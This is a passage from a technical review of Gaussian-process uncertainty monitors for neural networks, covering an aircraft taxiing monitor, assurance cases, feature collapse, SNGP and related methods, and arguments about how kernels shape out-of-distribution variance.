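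With nine ranges, the 30% rule alone would also let a model with no information about the aircraft's position report sufficient assurance. Asaadi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the model returns a uniform distribution when its observations differ from the data used to build it. But if all nine ranges are equally likely, the two outer ones, which lie beyond the limit, have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22%, which is below 30%. If the probability were instead spread evenly over the width of a 45-metre runway, 91% of it would lie beyond the limit.

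The system turned the probabilities into commands to stop, slow down or continue, using the chosen thresholds and a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to leave the runway. It also displayed them to a safety crew observing the aircraft.

Asaadi and colleagues compared the model with the neural network's own estimates in simulated conditions that were not used to develop either. In the table, "violations detected" is the share of true violations that a method recognised, which they report as specificity. "Unnecessary alarms" is the share of situations truly within the limit that a method judged to be outside it, which is 1 minus the sensitivity they report. The first three rows are for a network trained on clear and overcast afternoons, and the last two are for a network trained in different conditions.

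| Test condition | Violations detected, network | Violations detected, model | Unnecessary alarms, network | Unnecessary alarms, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for an additional check. The network's estimate was below 2 metres in 99% of the cases where the aircraft was actually beyond that limit. The model detected nearly all of these violations, but it also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the safe situations.

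The cause of the improvement is less clear. The decision trees learned the offset from images and true positions, so the model contains a second position estimator as well as the OOD variable, D. Asaadi and colleagues did not test the model without D, so the results do not show whether detecting unfamiliar images helped.

They also do not report how many violations each condition contained. If there were 20 independent violations, for example, detecting all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. They describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" about the model and admit that the validation is not exhaustive.

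### The monitor in a safety argument

Before an aircraft flies, a regulator needs reasons to believe that it is safe. An assurance case presents these reasons as a structured argument, in which evidence supports detailed claims and those claims support a general one. For taxiing, the claim that the aircraft will not leave the runway depends partly on the claim that its offset stays within the limit, which depends partly on the sensor's accuracy.

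An accurate sensor does not guarantee safe taxiing, because the controller may be bad, and some controllers can tolerate a poor sensor. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examined two networks for a similar taxiing system. One had a small bias on one side of the centerline, and the other made substantial errors at larger offsets on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily in the complete system because the controller was robust. A sensor alarm is therefore evidence against one claim that supports the safety of the aircraft, but the aircraft may still be safe.

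Sensor tests before deployment support the accuracy claim only for conditions like those tested. A monitor can make the test results count only while it raises no alarm. Denney and colleagues implement this by colouring the claims in the argument during operation. When an anomaly score crosses its threshold, the claim that depends on familiar inputs can change from green to red. A strict rule then turns the claim above it red too, while a more permissive rule does so only if none of the other supporting claims is green.

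Their display combines an anomaly detector with a forecast of the offset and a recommended action. The anomalies they show include shadows, hidden markings and a runway intersection where the centerline is missing, none of which could be identified from a label such as "clear noon".

The argument must then include evidence that the monitor works too. He and Schumann follow an industry standard, ASTM F3269, in which separately certified conventional software checks the learned component and switches to a trusted fallback if necessary. They add the option of switching to another neural network that performs better in the current conditions. The 2019 GP would be poorly suited to serve as an independent checker because its inputs are features calculated by the network it checks.

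Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, included runtime monitoring in a diagram of an accident it should help prevent. In the example, an aircraft is taxiing at 25 knots at dusk on a wet runway with low visibility. A controller malfunction or obscured centerline markings can lead to an excessive offset and then to a runway excursion. Runtime monitoring is one of four barriers before the excessive offset, alongside redundancy, switching away from a failed controller, and switching away from a failed vision system. Emergency braking is a fifth barrier, used after the offset becomes excessive.

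Each barrier must have an estimated probability of working when needed. Denney and Pai illustrate the calculation with invented figures for the barrier that disengages the vision network. If the barrier succeeds in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, its estimated reliability is 75%. If it then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations, a Bayesian update combines the two records and lowers the estimate to 30 successes out of 42, or 71%.

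The same operations raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the probability that markings are obscured and this barrier fails rises from 1.25% (0.05 × 0.25) to 1.9% (0.067 × 0.286). With the other barriers and the other cause included, the estimated probability of a runway excursion rises to 1.49 times its original value, even though no aircraft in the example has left the runway.

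Denney and Pai make these updates between missions, across many taxi operations and possibly a whole fleet, whereas a monitor works during a single operation. The slower calculation can show that foggy evenings have become more common or that operators have gradually relaxed a safety margin. To include a variance alarm in this calculation, engineers would have to record how often the markings were obscured and how often the alarm then came early enough for the aircraft to stop.

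## 2020 onwards: Gaussian processes on the features of neural networks

The designers of the 2019 aircraft monitor acknowledged that very different images can have similar features in a neural network. From 2020, researchers treated this as the main obstacle to using predictive variance with neural networks and began to change how the networks learn their features.

### Why not compare the images themselves?

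A GP can work directly on its inputs when there are few of them and each has a physical meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics*, Kasparian, Jeske and colleagues (2026) used three measurements at Jefferson Lab, a US particle accelerator, to predict how well the nuclear spins in an ammonia target line up. One was a microwave frequency, which ranged from 140.10 to 140.18 gigahertz in training. As they moved the frequency gradually out of that range, the GP's uncertainty kept rising. A neural network trained to predict its own variance did not clearly separate the familiar frequencies from the unfamiliar ones.

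Raw pixels don't provide such a useful distance. If an image of 100 by 100 pixels has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the two images are √10,000 = 100 apart. Painting a new object over a patch of 20 by 20 pixels changes at most 400 pixels, so the distance is at most 20. A GP on raw pixels would therefore give the shifted stripes a higher predictive variance than the image with the new object.

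Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, let a network learn the distance instead. If h(x) is the list of features that the network computes from input x, the new kernel is

k(x, x′) = k₀(h(x), h(x′))

where k₀ is a standard kernel. They trained the network's weights and the kernel settings together by maximising the GP's marginal likelihood, and used a grid of inducing points to handle a dataset of two million examples. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, extended the method to classification and to six million records of airline delays.

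Both papers reported better performance than networks alone. But *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that tests of deep kernel learning had mostly measured accuracy and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, not whether the variance rises on unfamiliar images.

### Feature collapse

Training a network to predict doesn't require it to preserve details that don't help its predictions. It may therefore map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse.

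Suppose two numbers, shape and brightness, describe an image completely. Two training images have shapes 0 and 1, and both have brightness 0. The GP has prior variance 1, length scale 1 and noise variance 0.01. A new image has the familiar shape 0 but a brightness of 5. Brightness never varied in training, so the network may scale it down or drop it. The table shows the effect on the variance.

| Share of the brightness difference kept | Distance to nearest training features | Predictive variance |
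|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the variance is as low as it is for a training image. The GP computes the variance correctly, but the features no longer contain the difference that should have triggered the alarm.

Deep kernel learning makes this worse, according to van Amersfoort and colleagues. The log marginal likelihood has two terms that depend on the model. The one measuring fit to the outputs settles at a constant as training converges, so further gains have to come from the other, −½ log |K + s²I|, which grows as the determinant shrinks. If the features of two training images are one length scale apart, the determinant is 1.01² − 0.61², or about 0.65. If the network gives both images the same features, the determinant falls to 1.01² − 1, or about 0.02, and the log marginal likelihood rises by 1.7.

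This term includes only the training images, so its effect on unfamiliar ones is indirect. A network that learns to discard differences between training images may also discard the differences that would identify an unfamiliar image.

### A limit on how far layers shrink distances

In 2020, Liu, Lin and colleagues proposed a remedy, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They first ask which class probabilities minimise the worst possible loss if nothing is known about the right answer outside the training domain. For a broad family of losses, the answer is a weighted average of the model's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes, where the weight on the model's probabilities is the chance that the input is inside the domain. For example, if a two-class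 model gives one class a probability of 0.95 and the input has a 60% chance of being inside the domain, the best probability for that class is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. A model therefore needs to judge whether an input is inside the domain, and Liu and colleagues use distance from the training data to do this.

Their method applies to networks made of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input:

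h(x) = x + g(x)

If the correction g changes by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1, it cannot cancel the whole difference between two inputs. The block then multiplies their distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. To keep α small, SNGP uses spectral normalization. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the weights down if this factor exceeds a chosen limit.

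The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1% of its original size. Liu and colleagues also found that layers that process images needed a looser limit for the best accuracy. They acknowledge that some other mechanism might explain part of the method's success. Van Amersfoort and colleagues later used a limit of 3, for which the guarantee does not hold.

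The second part of SNGP replaces the network's output layer with an approximate GP. It converts the features h into 1,024 random cosine waves, φ(h), and computes each class's output as a weighted sum of these waves. The variance of one class's output is

φ(h∗)ᵀ (I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ φ(h∗)

where h∗ is the feature list of the new input, φᵢ belongs to training example i, and pᵢ is the probability that the trained model gives that class for the example. The matrix takes one pass through the training data to compute.

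The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes confidently classified training examples reduce the variance less. The factor is 0.25 when pᵢ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when pᵢ is 0.99. If 100 training examples had the same features as the new input, the variance would fall from 1 to 0.04 with pᵢ at 0.5, but only to 0.50 with pᵢ at 0.99. An input in the middle of a well-known class can therefore have a higher variance than one near the boundary between two classes. Random features also cause the loss of variance described earlier, which van Amersfoort and colleagues reproduced in a one-dimensional SNGP trained on a million points.

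SNGP predicts by drawing several sets of class outputs from Gaussians with these variances and averaging the resulting probabilities, so a higher variance makes the class probabilities more equal.

### SNGP against deep ensembles

The usual benchmark for such methods is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Disagreement among the networks indicates uncertainty, but a system has to run all of them on every input. Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks.

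The first two result columns below show the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from the SVHN dataset or images from CIFAR-100 as the OOD inputs. AUPR summarises what share of alarms are genuine as the detection rate varies. The language column shows the AUROC for recognising requests outside the 150 types that a chatbot handles.

| Method | SVHN, AUPR | CIFAR-100, AUPR | Language, AUROC | Time per image |
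|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.897 | 3.9 ms |
| Distance limit only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.922 | 5.2 ms |
| GP layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.941 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.969 | 6.3 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 38.1 ms |

SNGP detected OOD images better than the ensemble and took about a sixth of the time. The two were effectively tied on language. The ensemble was more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (77.9% compared with 74.6%).

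On SVHN, either half of the method alone achieved most of the improvement, so the unconstrained network's features had not collapsed completely. Liu and colleagues scored the images with the Dempster-Shafer metric, which is calculated from the class outputs, rather than with the raw variance, because the metric worked better for this kind of model. These results support SNGP as a whole but are only indirect evidence for its variance.

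### Does the limit prevent collapse?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the effect of a distance limit on two deep kernel learning models, using CIFAR-10 images as normal inputs and SVHN images as OOD inputs. Without the limit, the 2016 model of Wilson, Hu and colleagues classified 93.6% of the normal images correctly, but its AUROC for OOD detection was 0.498, no better than chance. The limit raised its AUROC to 0.959 and the other model's from 0.876 to 0.958.

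This comparison changed the architecture as well as the constraint. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, while the constrained ones used a more modern Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet with neither a GP nor a limit reached 0.932 in the same paper. The gain from adding the GP and the limit is therefore best measured as the rise from 0.932 to about 0.958. An ensemble of five reached 0.967. SNGP scored 0.940 here, within the margin of error of the ordinary network. Nearly all these methods were scored by the entropy of their class probabilities rather than by Liu and colleagues' measure, which may explain part of the difference.

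The constrained version of the second model, called DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), replaces random features with inducing points placed among the network's features. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. DUE also extends the distance limit to batch normalization, a common step that rescales features between layers. SNGP had left this step unconstrained, and in ordinary trained networks it could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

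In one test, DUE predicted how much a treatment would help each of about 750 people in an infant health study, and the tenth of cases with the highest variance went to an expert. The variance helped to identify cases the model was likely to get wrong, since the typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when the expert received a random tenth. For an ensemble of five networks, referring the most uncertain tenth instead of a random tenth reduced the error from 1.14 to 0.76.

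### Gradual shift

Fog and daylight change gradually, unlike a switch between two separate image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested several single-network methods on images with increasing levels of noise, blur and other damage. They also used the CARLA driving simulator, lowering the sun step by step and increasing the rain.

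Their AUROC measures how well a score separates wrong predictions from right ones, not OOD inputs from normal ones. DDU, the density method in the table, fits a Gaussian to each class's features and treats low density as high uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, randomly switching off different units each time.

| Score | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
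| Entropy of a plain network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-network method to beat the plain network's entropy consistently. That holds for the damaged images, but in CARLA, the most realistic test, SNGP was marginally worse. They also varied the strength of the distance limit and found no clear relation to the quality of the uncertainty. They suspect that the limit ties the features to the wrong thing, distances between raw images, which mean little. That seems a serious problem for the theory behind SNGP, even if the method often works.

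*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) also found that features became less reliable as shift increased. It used driving images from London, the New Forest and Scotland, in order of increasing shift. From the New Forest to Scotland, the AUPR of feature-based methods for finding mistakes worsened by 27.3% relative to methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty, such as ensembles.

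### Adding a GP to a finished network

Retraining is often impractical, so other researchers left the network unchanged and fitted a GP to its behaviour. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) presents such a method, RED (Residual-based Error Detection). Like the aircraft GP, RED predicts the network's errors.

Each training example gets a target of 1 if the network classified it correctly and 0 if not. The GP learns the residual, the target minus the network's highest class probability. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 has a residual of −0.9. If a new input has a confidence of 0.95 and the GP predicts a residual of −0.6 from similar examples, the corrected score is 0.35. If the input is far from all training examples, the score goes back to 0.95 and only the GP's high variance gives a warning.

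RED's kernel is the sum of one kernel on the inputs and another on the network's class probabilities. An input unlike the training data can still produce class probabilities similar to those seen in training. Only the input kernel's contribution to the predictive variance then rises, and the increase will be small if that kernel's fitted prior variance is small.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 small datasets, to which they added random noise as OOD inputs. The variance detected these inputs significantly better than the network's own confidence on 101 datasets and worse on 9. With CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as OOD, the variance had an average precision of 86.3%, against 83.0% for the confidence. The corrected score was better than its competitors at finding ordinary mistakes. The method cannot learn from a network that makes no mistakes on the available data.

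Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, built a detector that needs no examples of mistakes or OOD inputs. They fitted a separate GP for each class to predict the network's raw output for that class from 32 features of an inner layer. For a new image, the detector uses the GP of the predicted class and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its forecast for that image and its forecasts for familiar images of the same class. This divergence depends on both the means and the variances of the forecasts. They set the threshold using the fifth of the normal data that they had kept out of the fitting.

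Most of this score can come from the mean. Suppose predictions for familiar images have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the prediction for a new image has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. The divergence is about 41.3, but it would be only 0.8 if the mean had stayed at 10. The method relies on the GP's mean returning to zero away from the data at least as much as on its variance rising.

The detector caught 76% of clothing images and nearly all images from three more varied datasets when handwritten digits were the normal data and the threshold accepted about 95% of them. It caught only 18% to 51% of OOD images, depending on the dataset, when ten ImageNet classes were the normal data. At these rates, a monitor in a car would miss about half or more of the unfamiliar scenes and raise a false alarm on one normal image in twenty.

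### The internal activity of larger networks

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, placed GPs inside the network. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, such as tanh. Their method, GAPA (Gaussian Process Activations), replaces that function with a GP whose prior mean is the function itself. The training observations are the function's own values, so the posterior mean equals the function everywhere and the network's predictions do not change.

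GAPA adds only a variance, which grows as a layer's weighted sums move away from sums stored while the network processed training data. Tanh is known exactly, so this variance is best understood as a measure of distance. GAPA then passes the variance forward through the network, where a weight of 3 multiplies it by 9 and a unit whose function has a slope of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.01. A unit on a flat part of its function passes on no variance unless it has a GP of its own.

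To run faster, GAPA groups the stored sums and uses only the 50 groups nearest each new input. With CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as OOD, its AUROC was 0.931 on a 44-layer network and 0.953 on a 56-layer one, compared with 0.901 and 0.940 for SNGP. The strongest competitor reached 0.928 and 0.960 but took about a hundred times as long to run.

They also attached GAPA to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B. They stored about 12 million sets of internal values from Wikipedia text and tested whether the resulting uncertainty could distinguish new Wikipedia passages from general web text. With more than about 1,000 stored groups, it did so better than any single rescaling of the model's outputs, even one chosen using the test results. GPs worked better in later layers than in middle ones.

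This shows that a GP can detect a change of text source from a language model's internal activity, but it is a modest result for a monitor. Bergna and colleagues note that the web text was probably familiar to LLaMA, so an alarm means that the text differs from the stored sample, not that it differs from what the model learned in training. The test also did not measure whether answers were worse when uncertainty was higher.

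### Comparison with simpler distance measures

The Mahalanobis distance is an alternative to a GP for measuring distance between a network's features. It measures how far an input's features lie from the average of a class, relative to the spread of that class in each direction. It needs one average per class and a covariance matrix, but no kernel.

In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, a Mahalanobis detector caught more OOD images than the GP on five of six datasets. On the dataset where the GP did best, the Mahalanobis detector caught 87% and the GP 51%. However, the Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of using OOD examples to set its threshold. The GP won easily on digits, but the comparison was poor because the Mahalanobis figures were averages over untuned settings and some other competitors had AUROCs below 0.1, which usually means that a score has been reversed. The GP's "AUROC"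 figures match the average of its acceptance and detection rates at one threshold, so they aren't comparable with the others.

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with Trust Score, which uses distances to the nearest training examples of each class. RED was significantly better at finding mistakes on 53 datasets and worse on 16, and there was no clear difference on 44. Bergna and colleagues compared GAPA with the density method DDU on networks trained to recognise digits or clothing. GAPA had an AUROC of 0.976 on digits and 0.993 on clothing, compared with 0.919 and 0.983 for DDU. The GP did modestly better in these two comparisons, but neither used a hard OOD problem with large images.

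*SIKA-GP* omits such a comparison. Its GP layer, on the small language model DistilBERT, recognised chatbot requests outside the known types with an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.841 and 0.849 for two other GP layers. It also trained more than twice as fast as the slower of the two. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of requests, plain BERT, a larger model, reached 0.897 without a GP, so the choice of network can evidently matter more than the choice of GP.

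All these detectors would fail equally if the features collapsed, because they can only measure distances that the network has preserved. If a GP's variance stays low on an image known to be unfamiliar, an engineer should check how far apart the features are before changing the kernel or the threshold.

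## 2021 onwards: the objection that the kernel, not the data, sets the variance

A GP on a network's features can have low variance on unfamiliar inputs even if the network preserves every difference between its inputs, because the variance also depends on the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argued more generally that nothing in Bayesian statistics itself makes uncertainty rise on OOD inputs. They count an input as OOD if it is improbable or impossible under the training distribution.

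D'Angelo and Henning studied Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one value for each. Researchers often test new approximations to this distribution on OOD benchmarks, which assumes that the exact distribution would do well. For infinitely wide networks, exact inference is equivalent to inference with a GP, so D'Angelo and Henning could check this assumption.

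### Two candidate functions

The objection starts with a thought experiment in which only two functions, g and h, are possible, and they differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range of inputs. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty remains anywhere, even far outside that range.

For example, let h(x) = g(x) + 1, with noise variance 0.1 and training inputs between 0 and 10. A typical observation multiplies the odds in favour of g by e⁵, about 150. After three observations, the odds are about three million to one, and the variance of the function value is about 0.0000003 at both x = 5 and x = 1,000,000.

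The calculation is correct. If g and h are the only possibilities, a prediction at a million is as safe as one at 5. But the low variance there comes from the assumption that nothing else is possible, which no observation between 0 and 10 can test.

A GP can behave in the same way. If the kernel equals 1 for every pair of inputs, the function is an unknown constant. Ten observations with noise variance 0.1 then reduce the variance from 1 to about 0.01 at every input.

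D'Angelo and Henning argue that neural networks escape this problem only if the functions that fit the training data disagree with one another elsewhere, and whether they do depends on the prior. Many people had expected the networks' flexibility to be enough, since they can represent far more than two functions.

### Why the squared exponential kernel works

The predictive variance can be written as

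k(x∗, x∗) − Σ βᵢ k(x∗, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ are the entries of (K + s²I)⁻¹k∗. With the squared exponential kernel, the first term is the same everywhere and each kernel value in the sum fades with distance from a training input. The sum therefore resembles a kernel density estimate. D'Angelo and Henning describe the variance as roughly a constant minus the training density.

The resemblance to a density estimate is loose, because a density estimate gives every training input the same positive weight, while a GP's weights change with the new input. D'Angelo and Henning incorrectly state that a GP's weights are never negative. With noise-free training inputs at 0, 1 and 2 and a length scale of 1, the weights for a new input at 3 are 0.22, −0.55 and 0.91. Also, as shown earlier, when noise is low, one neighbour reduces the variance almost as much as a thousand would.

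Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, give a more exact relation. They study a quantity that equals the predictive variance apart from a constant factor, a connection that *Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (2021) spells out for polynomial models. In an idealised limit of unlimited data, and for a broad class of distance-based kernels, the variance at an input with training density p is proportional to

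p^(d/2s − 1)

where d is the number of input coordinates and s measures the smoothness of the functions, with s greater than d/2. The exponent is negative, so the variance is higher where data are sparser. But the effect weakens as d approaches 2s. The Matérn kernels, a family that allows rougher functions than the squared exponential, show how much this matters. For the common version with smoothness 5/2, s is (5 + d)/2, and a hundredfold fall in density has the following effect.

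| Input coordinates | Rise in variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 times |
| 5 | 10 times |
| 25 | 2.2 times |
| 95 | 1.3 times |

So with many coordinates, the variance hardly distinguishes common inputs from rare ones within the training range, but it can still identify inputs outside that range. A second theorem by Pauwels and colleagues implies that, for kernels like these, the variance at an input with no training data around it stays above a fixed positive level no matter how much data accumulates elsewhere.

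The squared exponential kernel lacks this guarantee. Its functions are so smooth that exact values on a short interval determine them everywhere. The variance two length scales from 0 is 0.98 with one noise-free observation at 0, 0.37 with five packed closely around 0, and 0.008 with ten. Noise prevents this in practice, because tiny differences between neighbouring observations no longer reveal the function's higher derivatives. Setting the noise variance close to zero is therefore risky with this kernel.

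A perfect density estimate still detects OOD inputs less well than the best possible score, which also depends on the density of the OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider in-distribution inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the in-distribution data gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking larger values as more likely to be OOD gives 0.92, because it avoids flagging large negative inputs, which are nearly always in-distribution.

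### The kernels of infinitely wide networks

If a network's weights are random and its layers are infinitely wide, its output is a GP. Its kernel depends on the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant offsets (biases), the correlation between the function values at two inputs is

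[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

where θ is the angle between the inputs, seen as arrows from the origin. Distance does not appear. The inputs (1, 0) and (100, 0) are 99 apart, but the angle between them is zero and their correlation is 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.4 apart and have a correlation of 0.32. One noise-free observation at (1, 0) would remove all uncertainty at (100, 0). Biases weaken this effect, but D'Angelo and Henning included them and still found no general relation between kernel value and distance.

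The prior variance of a ReLU network also differs between inputs. With one input coordinate, one hidden layer and weight and bias variances of 1, the prior variance is 1.5 at x = 0 and 51.5 at x = 10. For image inputs, an all-black image has the lowest prior variance. Dividing the predictive variance by the prior variance would correct for these differences, but the result would still not track distance from the training data.

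*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) proves a related result for two-class GP classifiers. If a new input has low kernel values with all the training data, the classifier's uncertainty is high. The converse does not hold, and a kernel that overstates similarity makes OOD inputs undetectable.

D'Angelo and Henning compared kernels on 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With the squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the standard deviation did not follow the data, although the model fitted the training values well. In a second test, with training points in two concentric rings, only the squared exponential kernel of these two gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings.

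Networks of ordinary size behaved similarly. D'Angelo and Henning sampled the networks' weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that comes close to the exact distribution, so poor approximation is unlikely to explain the behaviour. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe had made the same argument in a 2021 workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, but only for problems with few input dimensions.

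### Digits and clothing

The longer paper adds images. D'Angelo and Henning divided MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). For each pair, they trained GPs on 1,000 images to predict −1 for one digit and 1 for the other. With the kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the highest uncertainty for a familiar test digit was much higher than the lowest uncertainty for an image of clothing.

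No threshold could classify both images correctly, but they were the worst cases in each set. The averages give a different impression:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
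| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel was the best of these four at detecting clothing. Its AUROC of 0.995 means it put about one pair in 200 in the wrong order, and the two images above are such a pair. On unfamiliar digits, all the differences were small compared with the variation between tasks.

Part of the ReLU kernel's success may come from image brightness rather than unfamiliarity. Clothing images have more bright pixels than digit images, so they start with a higher prior variance. If brightness does contribute, the same kernel would do badly on unfamiliar images that are darker than the digits. Dividing the predictive variance by the prior variance would test this explanation.

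The squared exponential kernel has a different problem with images, because some unfamiliar images are closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some familiar test digits are. No length scale can therefore keep all the familiar digits inside the low-variance region and all the unfamiliar images out. D'Angelo and Henning suggest using a better measure of distance between images. GPs on learned features are an attempt to do this.

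### Periodic data

Their last comparison uses 35 noisy observations of a sine wave over about two periods. One GP has a squared exponential kernel. The other has a periodic kernel,

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²)

where p is the period. This kernel returns to v whenever two inputs are a whole number of periods apart. An input a thousand periods beyond the data therefore has exactly the same variance as the matching input within the data, and a variance alarm would never respond to distance.

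The periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014 ± 0.008, compared with 0.029 ± 0.016 for the squared exponential. The reported ranges overlap, so this difference alone is weak evidence. The marginal likelihood separates the kernels more clearly, since the observed data were about 58 times as probable under the periodic kernel. An engineer who chose between the kernels by marginal likelihood would select the periodic one, which does not raise the alarm.

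### Generalising or raising an alarm

D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on OOD inputs can conflict. A model generalises well when its prior rules out most functions, for example all those that are not periodic. But the monitor works only if many functions that fit the training data remain possible and differ away from that data.

In a blog post, Gelada and Buckman describe priors under which the training data give no information about any other input. The GP equivalent is a kernel that equals zero for any two different inputs. Every new input then has the full prior variance, so a monitor would raise an alarm even on inputs similar to the training data. With a constant kernel, each observation lowers the variance equally at all inputs, so the monitor never raises an alarm. A useful monitor needs a kernel between these extremes, and the training data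 can guide that choice only within the range they cover.

A similar conflict affects classifiers trained to be uncertain on unfamiliar classes. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on such a classifier's error when familiar classes appear under new conditions, such as noise. The bound rises as the classifier becomes more uncertain on unfamiliar classes, provided the two kinds of input are similar enough. Some leading methods lost about 15% in accuracy on images with even slight noise. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in this way and measured an accuracy loss of more than 10% on images with covariate shift.

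Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that separates the uncertainty used for detection from the uncertainty in the class prediction, and report good detection with no loss of generalisation. This suggests that the conflict arises when one output has to serve both purposes, and can be avoided.

### Two replies

A designer can apply the same idea to GPs by giving the monitor its own kernel. The predictor can then use whatever kernel or network predicts best, while a separate GP with a distance-based kernel supplies the variance. The detector by Chen and colleagues has this structure, with squared exponential GPs fitted to the features of a trained classifier. The classifier's accuracy does not change, but the trade-off now produces false alarms, because the monitor will flag distant inputs that the predictor handles well.

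Another option is to change the network so that its own kernel depends on distance. D'Angelo and Henning found that a cosine activation gave nearly the same uncertainty as the squared exponential kernel on the two clusters. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, designed activations that imitate Matérn kernels, but only near the origin. Far enough away, the prior variance falls to zero and the uncertainty with it, much as in the relevance vector machine. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, removed this fault with periodic activations, such as sine and triangle waves. Although each unit's activation is periodic, averaging over random weights gives a kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs and can fade with distance. They report comparable performance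 on familiar data.

The other reply is to accept the low variance. If the data really are periodic, the prediction a thousand periods away is good, and an alarm there would be false. This is a fair answer when we have independent reason to expect the pattern to continue, as with tides. Having observed two periods is a much weaker reason, but the GP's variance is equally low in both cases because the kernel has periodicity built in as a certainty.

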